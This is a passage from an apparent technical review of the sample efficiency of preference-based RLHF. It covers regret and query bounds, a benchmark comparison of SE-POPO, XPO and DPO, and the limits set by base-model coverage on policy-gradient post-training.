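This bound limits how often training has to wait for people, but not how many questions they answer. Sekhari and colleagues showed earlier that regret of order √T requires a number of questions proportional to T in the worst case. D-optimal design may reduce the number on easier problems. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) bounds regret and the number of questions separately, and achieves a near-optimal balance between them for linear models.

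### Choosing prompts and responses

Language-model researchers can also choose which prompts to ask about. According to Zhao and Jun, Mehta and colleagues bounded how far the chosen response can fall short of the best one on any prompt, and Das and colleagues relaxed the assumptions to fit logistic answers better. For a linear reward, the bound by Das and colleagues is of order d/√(κT) after T questions, leaving out logarithmic factors. Getting within ε of the best response therefore takes about d²/(κε²) questions, a factor of d fewer than the randomised method needs.

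This guarantee applies only to responses the learner can choose to ask about. If a language model samples a short list of responses for each prompt, the learner can find the best response on each list but can't learn anything about a response that isn't on any of them. Spreading the samples across more prompts makes a rare response to any one prompt more likely to be missed. If the 2,000 samples are split equally among 100 prompts, each prompt gets 20, and the chance of seeing a particular 1-in-10,000 response falls from 18% to 0.2%.

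### Exploration against plain sampling

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO and XPO with a version of DPO that sampled both responses from the current policy. They used each method to train the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. A reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences.

| Result after three rounds | Plain sampling (DPO) | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
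| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues consider the first two rows the most relevant, because the same reward model scored responses in training and testing. On held-out prompts, exploration improved the win rate by less than one percentage point. The table has no confidence intervals, so this is close to a null result, although the paper describes SE-POPO's lead as large. The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a different judge, but XPO scored below plain sampling on MT-Bench. SE-POPO did best on four of the nine academic tests, plain sampling on three and XPO on two.

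*Exploratory Preference Optimization* reports more favourable results from an evaluation it calls preliminary. XPO outperformed plain DPO on the chat benchmarks and most academic ones. It also performed about as well as a model trained on four times as much data. That model's developers had used a simple form of exploration, pairing the best and worst of eight responses.

The choice of opponent had a modest effect in another of Chen and colleagues' experiments. After three rounds of DPO, the policy had a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model when both sampled responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. With the starting model as the opponent, the distribution of rewards also changed very little between rounds two and three, which fits the concern about weak opponents.

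Average win rates may not show the main benefit of exploration, because finding an excellent rare response to one prompt in a hundred can raise the average by at most one percentage point. A direct test would be to count how often each method finds responses that the starting model almost never produces.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their methods on balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences based on the task's true reward. Over ten runs, all versions performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version with D-optimal design performed best and needed significantly fewer questions. Every version explored randomly, so the test shows the value of selecting questions but not the value of exploration.

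### The base-model barrier

Even a perfect reward model doesn't ensure that training can find the best response. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies tasks where each prompt has exactly one correct response. The learner submits a response, and a checker reports whether it is correct. In the theory, training starts from a base model and changes only its last layer.

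Their results depend on how likely the base model is to produce the correct response to each prompt. The coverage profile at α is the share of prompts where this probability is below α. The likelihood quantile Q(ε) is the inverse, the probability below which the worst fraction ε of prompts fall. If the probability is 1 in 10,000 on 10% of prompts and at least 1 in 10 on the rest, then Q(0.05) is 1 in 10,000 and Q(0.15) is at least 1 in 10.

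To bring the average error down to ε, their version of policy-gradient training needs a number of checks of order

(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

apart from logarithms, where γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. In the example, 1/Q(ε) is at most 10 for an error of 15% but 10,000 for an error of 5%. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better with the same base model and checker.

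If the base model does no better than random guessing on the hardest prompts, 1/Q(ε) can reach k^N for responses of N tokens with k choices each. With ten tokens and 100 choices each, that is 10²⁰. A checker that reports after each token whether the response is correct so far reduces this term to about N × k, or 1,000, because the learner can find the correct tokens one at a time.

The limit also applies to checks by a learned reward model. People may therefore be able to teach the reward by answering a manageable number of questions, while the policy needs exponentially many computer checks to find a response that earns it. For the same reason, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' assumption of a routine that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward may be unrealistic for language models.

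In a simulation with 128 tokens and 32 choices per token, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² for four of 32 kinds of prompt. Checking whole responses never raised any of these four probabilities, while checking after each token raised their average. A test on 500 mathematics problems found that both Qwen3-8B and its base model failed completely on the hardest problems. With 64 responses per problem, the test would miss a correct response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 94% of the time.

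Unlike these checks, comparisons let a person prefer one wrong response to another. Suppose the person always prefers the response with more correct tokens. A learner that can compose its own responses could then change one token at a time, keep the preferred response, and find all ten correct tokens in at most 990 comparisons instead of around 10²⁰ checks.

If people instead consider all wrong responses equally bad, a learner that uses comparisons still needs at least half as many questions as the lower bound on checks. This is because two checks are enough to simulate a comparison, by checking both responses and drawing an answer with the right probability.
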